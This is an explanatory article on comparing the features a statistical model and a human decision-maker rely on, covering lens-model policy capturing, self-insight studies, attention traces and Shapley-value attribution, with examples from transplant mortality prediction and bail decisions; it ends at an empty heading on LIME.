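# Explaining disagreement between a model and a human decision-maker by the features each relied on

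## What it means to explain a disagreement by its features

When a statistical model and a person judge the same case differently, one way to explain the disagreement is to compare which features of the case each used, and how. A feature is any describable property of a case that can bear on the decision, such as a patient's creatinine level, a defendant's prior arrests or the floor area of a flat. Psychologists call features cues, and since the 1950s they have fitted equations to people's judgments to work out how people weigh cues and why two experts disagree. More recently, computer scientists have developed feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each feature a share of a model's output for one case. Comparing the results of these two kinds of analysis gives a feature contrast, which is a statement of how the model's and the person's use of features differ, for one case or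 over many.

### A transplant patient on day 13

*Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for patients who have received blood-forming stem cells from a donor. Each day, the model estimates a patient's probability of dying within the next seven days, using 22 laboratory values from the previous two weeks and five background items such as age group and diagnosis. The team developed it on records from 891 patients at the University Hospital of Düsseldorf, then asked a physician with more than 30 years of experience with these transplants to review 20 of the cases.

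The model's estimated risk for patient 664 rose twice, between days 5 and 13 after the transplant and again between days 52 and 68. The estimate exceeded 70% during the first rise, but the physician, looking at the laboratory values from the same days, would still have given the patient a good chance of survival. By the second rise he also considered the patient to be in severe danger, and the patient died on day 69.

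The model came with a heatmap showing how much each laboratory value contributed to its estimate. On day 13, the largest contributions came from lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged tissue, and creatinine, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys work poorly. The physician judged the laboratory values from that period clinically relevant but still disagreed about the risk. The heatmap therefore does not explain the disagreement, since he could largely accept the reasons it listed. Perhaps he gave the two values less weight, thought something reassuring offset them, or expected treatment to lower them. He may also have been thinking of a period longer or shorter than seven days, since the published account does not say what period his "good chance" covered. The patient's death does not settle who was right on day 13 either, because it came eight weeks later and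 the forecast covered only seven days.

*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, a study of emergency triage, adds two cautions about such lists. (SHAP is an attribution method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.) First, a feature's share measures how much it contributed to the prediction and does not show that it caused the outcome. Second, when two features are correlated, credit can shift from one to the other between patients or after retraining. Creatinine and urea both track kidney function, so if SHAP assigns the credit to urea and a physician cites creatinine, the model and the physician may well be responding to the same failing kidneys.

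Across the 20 cases, Rucks and colleagues noticed more generally that the model often gave high importance to urea and total protein, while the physician relied more on leukocytes and platelets, especially when he suspected a relapse or poor recovery of the bone marrow. This happened even when the two agreed about the overall risk, so agreement on the answer is no evidence of agreement on the features. The study shows that such differences occur, but not how common they are, because only one physician reviewed 20 old cases, some of them picked because they were hard.

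### Sources of disagreement

A model and a person can disagree for at least seven reasons, and a feature contrast is good at finding only some of them. The examples in the table are invented and all use the transplant setting.

| Source | Example | What a feature contrast reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Different features available | The physician sees that the patient is jaundiced and confused; the model has only the laboratory values and background items | A gap on one side, provided that someone has recorded the missing feature |
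| Different weights | Both treat high creatinine as a bad sign, but it raises the model's estimate far more | The difference itself, with its size |
| Opposite directions | A rising leukocyte count lowers the model's estimate, because it usually means recovering marrow; the physician suspects infection | The difference itself, if the method keeps plus and minus signs |
| Different readings of the same value | The physician files a slightly raised value under "normal"; the model responds to the exact number | A difference in contribution, without its cause |
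| Different combinations | The physician worries about creatinine only when urea is up as well; the model adds the two separately | Little, unless the method also measures features in pairs |
| Different thresholds or aims | Both put the risk at 30%; the physician would act at 20%, the alarm sounds at 50% | Nothing: the contributions match and the decisions differ |
| Inconsistency | The physician would judge the same chart differently next week | Nothing directly: it stays behind as a remainder |

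Much of this list follows *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which sorts the ways human and machine decisions can differ by task, input, processing and output. A feature contrast can mislead when the difference lies in the task. A banker may care about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default, while the model scores only the default risk. Or the model may predict a stand-in for the outcome that matters. The paper cites a hospital tool that predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need for it, and so contributed to worse care decisions for Black patients than for white ones. A clinician who disagreed with that tool would have differed from it on many features. A chart of those differences would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the clinician was judging need while the tool was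 predicting cost.

Private information, which one side has and the other lacks, also makes disagreements harder to explain. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees the patient's physical condition, which is hard to codify for a model. A comparison restricted to shared features will then misattribute the doctor's reason, which may appear as an odd weight on some laboratory value that correlates with that condition. Both sides can also lack the same information. Patient 448 in the Düsseldorf review died early after the transplant, though the model's risk estimate never exceeded 18% and the physician also found the early laboratory values largely unremarkable. The model and the physician did not disagree, so comparing the features each relied on could not have warned anyone.

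Inconsistency is the part of a person's judgments that their estimated judgment policy, the regular way in which they turn features into judgments, does not reproduce. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, show how much disagreement it can produce by itself. They approximate the agreement between two judges over many cases as

r ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

where r is the correlation between the two sets of judgments, G is the correlation between the outputs of the linear equations fitted to each judge, and R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each equation reproduces its own judge. A linear model reproduces itself perfectly, so with such a model on one side the formula reduces to G times the person's R. In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 managers of insurance agencies evaluated job candidates, and their R values ran from .45 to .70. Put a linear model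 with exactly a manager's own weights next to that manager (G = 1) and the two would still correlate at only .45 to .70. Not all of that shortfall is random, since a linear equation also misses curves and combinations that a person applies quite regularly. But some of it is, and an explanation that finds a feature behind every single disagreement will invent reasons for the random part.

People also invent reasons for their disagreements. Doherty and colleagues quote the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who argued in 1976 that when people in conflict can find no systematic difference in policy, they explain the conflict by motives and ability and suspect the other side of something sinister.

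### Three senses of "relied on"

Relying on a feature can mean three things, and the methods for inferring reliance do not all measure the same one.

Explaining a disagreement by a feature can mean, first, that the judgment would change if the feature changed. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses a precise version of this idea from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of feature values is an actual cause of an output if three conditions hold: the values and the output both occurred; some change to those values, with chosen other features held where they were, would have removed the output; and no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. The last condition matters when either of two alarming values would have been enough to produce the output. Changing only one leaves the output the same, so only the pair counts as the cause.

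In a second, statistical sense, the phrase means that the person's judgments vary with the feature across many cases. In everyday speech, it often means only that the decision-maker says the feature mattered.

Suppose that a reader scores university applications by grades alone, except that she rejects any file without a signed form. She sincerely believes that the essay also sways her. In this year's pile, good essays tend to come with good grades, and every file has its form. Rewriting the essay would not change her score, so she did not rely on it in the counterfactual sense. Yet her scores rise with essay quality across the pile, and she will say that the essay counted. An analyst who includes grades in the equation can correct the mistake about the essay, given enough files in which essay quality and grades don't match. She also relied on the form, since removing it would make an application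 fail, but no analysis of these files can detect this because the form never varies, and she would not think to mention it.

Real judges show a similar gap between what they say and what their decisions follow. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which volunteers assigned salaries to written profiles of faculty colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave each item. For all 40, the weights fitted to their decisions predicted their judgments of further profiles better than the stated weights did. In another study in the same article, 40 accounting students each rated 160 hypothetical job offers, and 11 of them later tried to pick their own fitted policy out of the full set of 40. Seven chose correctly, though each had only about a one in 40 chance of doing so by guessing. People seem to recognise their policy much better than they can describe it. Doherty and colleagues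 also warn that a fitted equation can be useful without mirroring the mental steps behind the judgment, so the second sense of reliance should not be treated as a record of thought.

The Düsseldorf finding looks weaker in this light because it measures reliance differently for the model and the physician. The model's preference for urea and total protein comes from a calculation on the model itself, while the physician's preference for leukocytes and platelets comes from what he attended to and commented on in a case review. Rucks and colleagues describe no test that altered a value to see whether his verdict changed. Some of the difference between the model and the physician could come from this difference in measurement alone.

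### Fact and foil

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unilateral explanation" for one that justifies the model's output without taking into account what the recipient thought. A heatmap like the one for patient 664 is an example. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", where "this" is the fact, or the choice that needs explaining, and "that" is the foil, or the alternative it is compared with.

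Whether an explanation is good depends on the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do either. Miller also describes a program that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and feet are all sound reasons for the label, but citing them doesn't help someone who expected "magpie", since magpies have them too. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller holds that the answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the side of the foil. Giving a complete explanation for each side, as in printing the physician's reasons next to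 the model's, would be longer and would leave the recipient to find that difference alone.

Miller separates two kinds of contrastive question. The first compares something that happened with something that did not, as in "Why a crow rather than a magpie?" The second compares two things that both happened, as in "Why did this system answer A, but that one B?", and he allows for two different models receiving the same input. (He calls the second event a surrogate, but this section uses "foil" for both kinds.) A disagreement between a model and a person who has already answered is of the second kind. If the person has not answered yet, a system can predict their likely choice and use that as the foil, as Buçinca and colleagues do, which makes the question one of the first kind.

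In the bird example, a crow and a magpie look different, so the explanation can cite features visible in the picture. The model and the physician, however, had the same laboratory values for patient 664, so their disagreement must come from how each used those values or from something only one of them knew. An adequate answer would be something like "creatinine raised the model's estimate by a large amount and the physician's by a small one". An ordinary attribution does not supply this, because its foil is a baseline such as an average patient. It explains why the model's estimate is 70% rather than the usual figure, but the physician would be asking why it differs from their own.

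Contrastive explanations are also easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have altered the output ("with normal creatinine, the risk would have stayed below 50%"), whereas a contrastive explanation compares two answers to the same input. Buçinca and colleagues note that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers.

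### The steps of a comparison

Explaining a disagreement by its features starts with recovering the features each side relied on. For the model, this means choosing an attribution method. For the person, it usually means fitting a statistical model to their past decisions, or to those of a group like them, because stated reasons are a poor substitute. The comparison then needs features that both sides could have used, with contributions measured on the same scale and from the same baseline. Otherwise, some of the differences will come from how the contributions were measured.

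The next step is to judge which differences matter, but the contrast can't guide that judgment. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction between how a model decides and how the case ought to be decided. Feature explanations help people understand only the first. To spot an error, people must rely on their own beliefs about which features are relevant and how they work, and those beliefs may also be wrong. A physician who learns that the model relies on total protein still has to decide on medical grounds whether to rely on it too.

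The last step is to show the result to the person, who need not accept or reject it as a whole. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while an AI system recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening condition for which practice varies a good deal. Some ignored the recommendation, some followed or overrode all of it, and others negotiated by weighing each part separately and following or adjusting it.

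## Finding out what the person relied on

An analyst can run a model on the same case a thousand times, changing one value each time and recording the output. A physician would tire of this and remember the earlier answers, so the evidence about what a person relied on is mostly indirect. It comes from the person's past decisions, their own account, or traces of attention such as eye movements.

### Past decisions

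The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception, started from the fact that people often have to judge things they cannot observe from things they can. The Brunswik Society (2025), which continues his line of research, gives the example of weather forecasting, where the observable features include today's temperature. In Brunswik's lens model, the features stand between the person and the outcome like a lens. The outcome depends on the features in one way, the person's judgment depends on them in another, and the judgment is accurate to the extent that the two match. In 1964, Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned this picture into statistics, with each side written as a weighted sum of the same features. The person's side is

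J = b₀ + Σ bᵢCᵢ + e

where J is the judgment, Cᵢ is the value of feature i and b₀ is a constant. The weight bᵢ is the amount by which the judgment changes when feature i rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The remainder e is whatever the weighted sum misses. Researchers call the fitting of this equation policy capturing or judgment analysis, two names that, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), were synonyms through the 1980s and have since come apart.

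The method needs a set of cases with their features recorded, and the person's judgment of each. It then finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the equation's outputs and those judgments. The University of Pennsylvania's *Guessing means* gives a small example in which a person predicts a third mark, F, for each of six students from two other marks, P and M. The equation fitted to the person's judgments, J, is J = 0.76 + 0.49P + 0.50M, so this person treats the two marks as equally informative. Fitting the real third marks instead gives F = −2.3 + 0.33P + 0.71M, which puts about twice as much weight on M as on P. For a student with a P of 50 and an M of 80, the person guessed 66 and the real mark was 71, as one would expect from someone who gives M too little weight.

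For yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression passes the weighted sum through a curve that turns it into a probability. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) fitted such an equation to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, using 45 yes-or-no features that a language model had coded from the cases. Given one case in which the court found a violation and one in which it did not, the equation gives the first a higher probability of violation about 71% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the equation captures part of how the court decides but misses much of it.

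### How far to trust the weights

The standard error of a weight is roughly the amount by which the estimate would vary if the person judged other sets of similar cases. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, lists the quantities it depends on, which combine as

SE(bᵢ) = (s_J / sᵢ) × √[(1 − R²_J) / ((1 − R²ᵢ)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_J and sᵢ are the standard deviations of the judgments and of feature i, m is the number of cases, and k is the number of features. R²_J is the share of the variation in the judgments that the equation reproduces, and R²ᵢ is the share of the variation in feature i that the other features predict.

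Correlated features cause trouble because of that last quantity, R²ᵢ. If the other features predict nothing about feature i, it is 0. If they predict three quarters of its variation, the standard error doubles, and bringing it back down takes about four times as many cases. If they predict it perfectly, the formula divides by zero and no number of cases is enough. Suppose creatinine and urea always had identical values on a common scale. A physician who gave creatinine a weight of 6 and ignored urea would make the same judgments as one who did the reverse, or one who gave each a weight of 3, so we couldn't determine from their decisions which weights they had used.

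Software may still report a single answer. Weller and Barkett use ridge regression, which adds a penalty based on the squares of the weights. Weights of 3 and 3 incur a smaller penalty than weights of 6 and 0, so the method would report 3 and 3 whichever physician it was fitted to.

A better remedy is to collect cases in which the features don't follow their usual correlation. If the records contain too few, an analyst can invent patients with high creatinine and normal urea, but a physician may find such patients odd and judge them differently from real ones. Brunswik wanted researchers to preserve the properties of the environment they meant to draw conclusions about.

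For four to ten uncorrelated features, Beckstead reports a recommended minimum of 50 cases and another author's suggestion that 80 or 90 would be better. Judging that many cases is feasible but takes time. In one study he cites, 77 people took an average of an hour and a quarter to judge 100 cases with 12 features each.

With too few cases, an analyst may also wrongly conclude that the person ignored a feature. Analysts commonly count a feature as "used" only if its weight is statistically significant, meaning that an estimate so far from zero would be unlikely if the true weight were zero. In Beckstead's example with six features and 30 cases, one weight fails this test. If the true weight were as large as the estimate, the test would miss it 58% of the time. The same weight would have passed with ten more cases of the same kind. The number of features counted as used also depends on the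 significance threshold. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe the antipsychotic haloperidol, the average number of symptoms "used" was 2.4 at the customary 5% threshold and 1.0 at the strictest threshold reported.

In one of Beckstead's examples, seven livestock judges rated breeding pigs. An average of 10.1 features per judge were statistically significant when the judges rated 128 written descriptions with 11 uncorrelated features, but only 0.9 were when they rated eight photographs twice. The original researchers thought that the judges needed less information from the photographs because real features are correlated. Beckstead points out that the photograph design had only 16 ratings per judge, and that for four of the seven judges the typical feature was more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions. Estimates from 16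 ratings are rough and tend to be too high, so this doesn't show that the judges used more information from the photographs, but it does undermine the claim that they used less.

The choice between raw and standardised weights also matters. A raw weight is the change in judgment per unit of the feature, whereas a standardised weight also depends on how much the feature and the judgments vary in that set of cases. In *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), 14 people judged cases under three different patterns of correlation between features. Their standardised weights changed significantly from one pattern to another, but their raw weights did not. This favours raw weights for comparing a person with a model, although a test with 14 people could have missed a modest change in the raw weights.

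### What decades of fitted equations show

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled about five decades of lens model studies. Their working paper covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with an average of 19 people per task and 88 judgments per person. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks from 86 papers. The figures below are the working paper's.)

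| Correlation between | Average |
|---|---|
| People's judgments and their own fitted equations | 0.80 |
| Their fitted equations and the equations fitted to the outcome | 0.81 |
| Their judgments and the outcome | 0.55 |
| Their fitted equations and the outcome | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.80 means that a simple weighted sum reproduces a little under two thirds of the variation in a person's judgments. This is enough to make the method useful, but the rest is left to inconsistency, curved relationships, combinations of features, and features that nobody recorded. The equations for people's judgments also matched the equations for the outcome less closely in tasks with more than three features (0.71) than in simpler ones (0.88), and disagreements that need explaining usually involve more than three.

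The last two rows show that an equation fitted to a person tends to predict the outcome better than the person does, probably because it applies the person's policy consistently. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, since Karelaia and Hogarth note that only a test on new cases could properly establish it. A later review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, also criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have biased their estimates.

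Even when an equation predicts well, its weights may be wrong. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, claimed that linear models with random weights predict outcomes better than human judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. If so, very different weights must often give similar predictions. An equation could therefore closely reproduce a physician's judgments and still be wrong about whether the physician relied more on urea or on creatinine.

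The same problem arises with decision trees, which reach an answer through a short chain of yes-or-no questions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to model the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they collected all the small trees that performed about as well as the best one. One magistrate had 7 such trees and another had 1,188. Trees that predict equally well can use quite different features, so the team averaged each feature's importance over many models. Reporting only one model of a person would hide this uncertainty.

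Giving each feature a single weight also assumes that the person uses it the same way every time. Brunswik thought that people substitute one feature for another as circumstances require, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the standard method cannot capture this. If a physician considers urea only when the creatinine result seems unreliable, the method would assign urea a small weight in every case.

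### The person's own account

Asking the person is much quicker than policy capturing. A researcher can have them set a slider for each feature, rank the features, divide 100 points among them, or think aloud while deciding. The first three methods produce stated weights. Thinking aloud produces a list of things the person mentioned, usually without weights, but it can reveal features the researcher had not thought to include. Unlike policy capturing, all four methods also work for a single case.

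In the study of faculty salaries, people's stated weights predicted their judgments less well than fitted weights did, which is typical of research on self-insight. Beckstead cites a series of reviews, beginning with one by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, that found relatively poor self-insight. Beckstead also notes that people regularly report using more features than the equations fitted to their judgments show.

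In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments, and that they offer a plausible theory instead when asked for reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered. The researchers didn't need a fitted equation to identify the influence of position, because the pairs differed in nothing else. But hardly anyone would consider position a good reason for choosing stockings, so the result may be weak evidence about a physician who reports having relied on creatinine, which is a respectable reason.

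A mismatch between the features a person reports using and the fitted weights can come from errors in either one. If a physician claims to use six features but only two have significant weights in the fitted equation, the physician may be wrong about the other four, or there may have been too few cases to detect their effect. The finding that people overstate how many features they use depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold for significance.

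Recognition tests don't require people to give numbers. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, who ran the one with the accounting students, followed it with a larger study in 1992, in which 35 of 77 people identified their own policies. Beckstead objects to both results because the researchers had replaced every non-significant weight with a zero, and most participants said they had used the zeros to find their own policy. Remembering which features one ignored is a kind of self-insight, but it is cruder than knowing how much weight one gave to the rest. The zeros also depended on a strict 1% significance threshold, and a looser one would have changed the pattern people were looking for.

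In a similar study of prescribing that Beckstead describes, British family doctors judged 100 constructed cases with 13 features and rated how much each feature influenced them. About ten months later, 32 of them tried to pick out their own policies (the weights they gave the features) from among their colleagues'. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) reports that the doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones fitted to their decisions. If the stated weights captured something about the doctors' thinking that the fitted weights missed, we would expect the doctors to recognise the stated ones more easily.

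These studies give some reason to use people's accounts as a check on a fitted policy. An analyst could show a physician several policies, including the one fitted to the physician's own decisions, and ask which fits best. If the physician chose the wrong one, the analyst would have reason to recheck the equation. A correct choice would be weaker evidence that each weight is right, because the physician might recognize the policy from one or two distinctive features.

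### Traces of attention

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. A cheaper method hides each item of information on a screen until the person clicks on it, and records which items they open and in what order. Both measure attention during the decision, so they do not depend on the person's memory or willingness to answer honestly.

However, people often look at things for reasons other than relying on them. A physician may stare at a number because it is hard to read, or open an item because it is first on the screen. A feature can also influence a judgment when the physician barely looks at it, as when they already know the patient's age. Even careful attention doesn't show the direction of the influence, since a physician who looks at the leukocyte count for a long time could take a rise as good news or as bad.

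In their second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 family doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' selections resembled their own ratings of what influenced them, but did not resemble the weights fitted to their decisions. Harries and colleagues raise the possibility that people know what they attended to and report that when asked what they used. This would explain why stated and fitted weights match poorly and why people tend to list too many features. It would also mean that agreement between a person's gaze and their stated reasons does not independently confirm those reasons, since both may reflect attention. Error in the fitted weights could still account for some of their mismatch with the other two measures.

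When a physician opens the platelet count, finds it normal and moves on, the record of what they viewed is the same whether an abnormal count would have changed their decision or they checked only out of habit.

Traces are more useful for ruling features out. If a physician never opened the urea result and had no other way of knowing it, it did not affect the judgment. An analyst can remove it from that case before looking for differences with the model. An analyst using policy capturing alone would assume that the physician had seen every value in the record.

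### One decision, one person and the average person

A single decision cannot show how a person weighted the features. Suppose a reader of university applications gives a 7 to an applicant with 8 for grades and 6 for the essay. She may have weighted the two equally (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7). She may have used only the grades, with a weight of 0.875, or relied mainly on the essay, with weights of 0.2 for grades and 0.9 for the essay. All three sets of weights give 7. For a second applicant with the two marks reversed, they would give 7, 5.25 and 8.4, so if the reader were perfectly consistent, her second score would show which of the three she used. Real readers are inconsistent, and real applications have more than two features, so it takes dozens of decisions to separate the possibilities.

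To explain a single disagreement, an analyst therefore applies a policy estimated from the person's other cases. This shows what the person would usually have done with these features, but not whether they did so this time. The analyst can at least compare the policy's prediction with the actual judgment. If a physician's usual policy implies a risk of 30% and the physician said 60%, the fitted weights cannot explain that judgment or why it differed from the model's. If the person is willing, the analyst can also change one feature of the case and ask again. This tests the decision directly, but only for that feature, and the person may repeat their first answer to be consistent.

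Few people have made 80 recorded decisions on comparable cases. Researchers can instead fit one equation to everyone's decisions, which works to the extent that people weigh the features similarly. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, summarise earlier research as showing that even people with considerable experience of a task differ substantially in how they weigh its features. If half the physicians in a hospital rely on creatinine and half on platelets, the equation would describe an average physician who relies moderately on both. No actual physician decides that way, so contrasting this average with the model would mislead all of them.

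The Harris County magistrates differed widely from one another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The trees for one magistrate were wrong on about 6% of that magistrate's own cases and much more often on the cases of two colleagues. The trees transferred fairly well between another pair. The defendant's age ranked among the most important features for all 21 magistrates, and the number of previous warrants did for 19, but whether the defendant was African American ranked among the top 15 features for 12. A single model of "the magistrate" would get the importance of age roughly right for everyone, but would either attribute a reliance on race to nine people who showed little sign of it or miss it in the other 12.

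An average model is easier to defend when the aim is to describe an institution. Weller and Barkett want to know how a court as a whole has weighed its cases, whether or not any particular judge decides that way. An average model may also be the only option for someone who has just started using a system, as long as nobody presents the result as that person's own reasoning. As a compromise, multilevel models estimate the group's weights and each individual's together, so a newcomer's estimated weights start close to the group's and move away as their decisions accumulate. Karelaia and Hogarth recommend such models for future research, but they could not use them on the old studies because few had published data on individuals.

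### Features that the data omit

When a person uses information that the data omit, its effect can be wrongly attributed to a recorded feature that correlates with it. Suppose that a physician adds 5 percentage points to a patient's risk for each step up in creatinine, and 20 points if the patient is confused, but the data do not record confusion. If the chance of confusion rises by 30 percentage points with each step in creatinine, the fitted weight on creatinine will be about 5 + 20 × 0.3 = 11 points. The physician will seem to rely on creatinine more than twice as heavily as they do. If confusion were unrelated to creatinine and every other recorded feature, the fitted weights would be right on average, but the physician's response to confusion would be left unexplained and look like inconsistency.

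Adding more cases does not fix this, because it only brings the estimate closer to 11. The same problem affects the Harris County result on race. A magistrate's apparent reliance on race could partly reflect something correlated with race but missing from the court data, and the importance scores alone cannot separate that from reliance on race itself.

About 18% of the decisions Manchanda and colleagues studied were ones that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict. To find out what the data lacked, the team read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to an error on a form, to charges or custody outside the county, or to details that the magistrate knew and the data omitted. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One was released without a cash payment and the other was not, and the written reasons cited how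 violent each assault had been, which the data did not record. Explaining all 100 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reads a file looking for an unrecorded detail will usually find one. Still, the study makes it hard to dismiss the decisions a fitted policy misses as noise.

The team then removed all the unexplained cases, partly to stop the missing information from distorting the importance of the recorded features. In the remaining cases, simple trees reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Some of that accuracy comes from removing the cases that the trees got wrong. The removal is a more serious problem for explaining disagreements, because a magistrate who knows something that the data omit is especially likely to depart from what any model of the data would predict. The discarded cases may therefore include the disagreements that most need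 explaining.

Lens model research offers one way to detect missing information without reading files. If a person's remainder is pure inconsistency, it should be unrelated to the part of the outcome that the recorded features fail to predict. If the two are correlated, the person probably knew something useful that the data lack, or used the recorded features in a valid way that a weighted sum cannot express. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average correlation of 0.03 in tasks where the researchers supplied the values of the features, 0.13 where people had to find or infer the values themselves, and 0.17 in tasks involving experts. These correlations are small, but they fit the idea that people who gather their own information, as physicians and magistrates do, use some that researchers miss. The correlation cannot identify the missing feature, so someone still has to read the file or ask the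 person. People may describe their own weights poorly, but they can still name something that nobody wrote down.

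## Finding out what the model relied on

A model can use only its inputs, so an analyst can check whether it had information about how violent an assault was. The hard part is deciding how much of an output to attribute to each feature.

If the model is a weighted sum, like the equations fitted to people's decisions, a feature's contribution is just its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. But many models are neural networks or combinations of hundreds of decision trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no single weight describes it.

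### Shapley values

Suppose that an invented model estimates a transplant patient's risk of death from creatinine and urea, each of which is either normal or high.

| | Urea normal | Urea high |
|---|---|---|
| **Creatinine normal** | 10% | 10% |
| **Creatinine high** | 20% | 50% |

A patient with high creatinine and high urea gets an estimate of 50%, which is 40 points more than a patient with normal values. If we start from normal values and raise creatinine first, the estimate goes from 10% to 20%, and raising urea then takes it to 50%, so creatinine gets 10 points and urea 30. If we raise urea first, the estimate stays at 10%, and raising creatinine then takes it to 50%, so urea gets 0 points and creatinine 40. Each feature's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 25 points for creatinine and 15 for urea.

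For any number of features d, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is always ½ when the model has only two features. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

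Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to models under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up contributions, only Shapley values have three properties together. The contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because it involves every set of features. The Düsseldorf model's 27 features form about 134 million sets, so software usually samples them or takes shortcuts that work for one type of model.

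The list of contributions also doesn't show how the features combine. A second model that always added 25 points for high creatinine and 15 for high urea would give this patient the same estimate and the same Shapley values. But for a patient with high urea alone, the first model would estimate 10% and the second 25%.

### The choice of baseline

In the example, a feature was "absent" when it had its normal value. An analyst could instead compare the patient with another patient on the ward who has high creatinine and normal urea. The starting estimate is then 20%, creatinine contributes nothing, and urea contributes the remaining 30 points. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the patient with different foils.

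Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary a baseline can be. They explain one man's prediction from a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. His gender contributes nothing if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. They recommend averaging over many baselines taken from real data, which avoids this problem, but the analyst must still decide whose data to use. If a physician compares a patient with others on day 13 after a transplant, and the software compares the same patient with everyone on every day, the contributions calculated for the physician and the software will differ even if both use the laboratory values in the same way.

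### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the analyst must also decide whether the known values should affect what the software fills in for the missing ones. For marginal Shapley values, the software ignores the correlation and fills in values from patients in general. For conditional Shapley values, it uses only patients who match on the known features.

A model might use creatinine alone, estimating a risk of 10% if it is normal and 30% if it is high. In the hospital's records, half the patients have high creatinine and high urea, and half have normal values of both, so the average estimate is 20%. For a patient with high values, the marginal method gives creatinine 10 percentage points and urea none. Under the conditional method, high urea implies high creatinine, so either value alone raises the estimate to 30%. Each feature therefore gets 5 points, although the model does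 not use urea.

Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a mortality model, trained on real data, that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which influenced the model.

Conditional values can help an auditor find out whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through a correlated feature. But they require the analyst to know how the features vary together, which is typically unknown and has to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional values highly sensitive to sparse data. Marginal values are easier to estimate and better at showing which inputs the model calculates with, but they involve running the model on improbable patients,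 such as those with high creatinine and normal urea, about whom it may have learned little.

The name SHAP covers both versions. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, normally gives marginal values, while TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for decision trees, can give either kind. For a comparison with a physician, it may be best to avoid the choice by treating creatinine and urea as one feature, kidney function, which contributes 10 points under either method in the example. The physician's separate weights on the two would be hard to estimate anyway.

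### LIME and counterfactual changes

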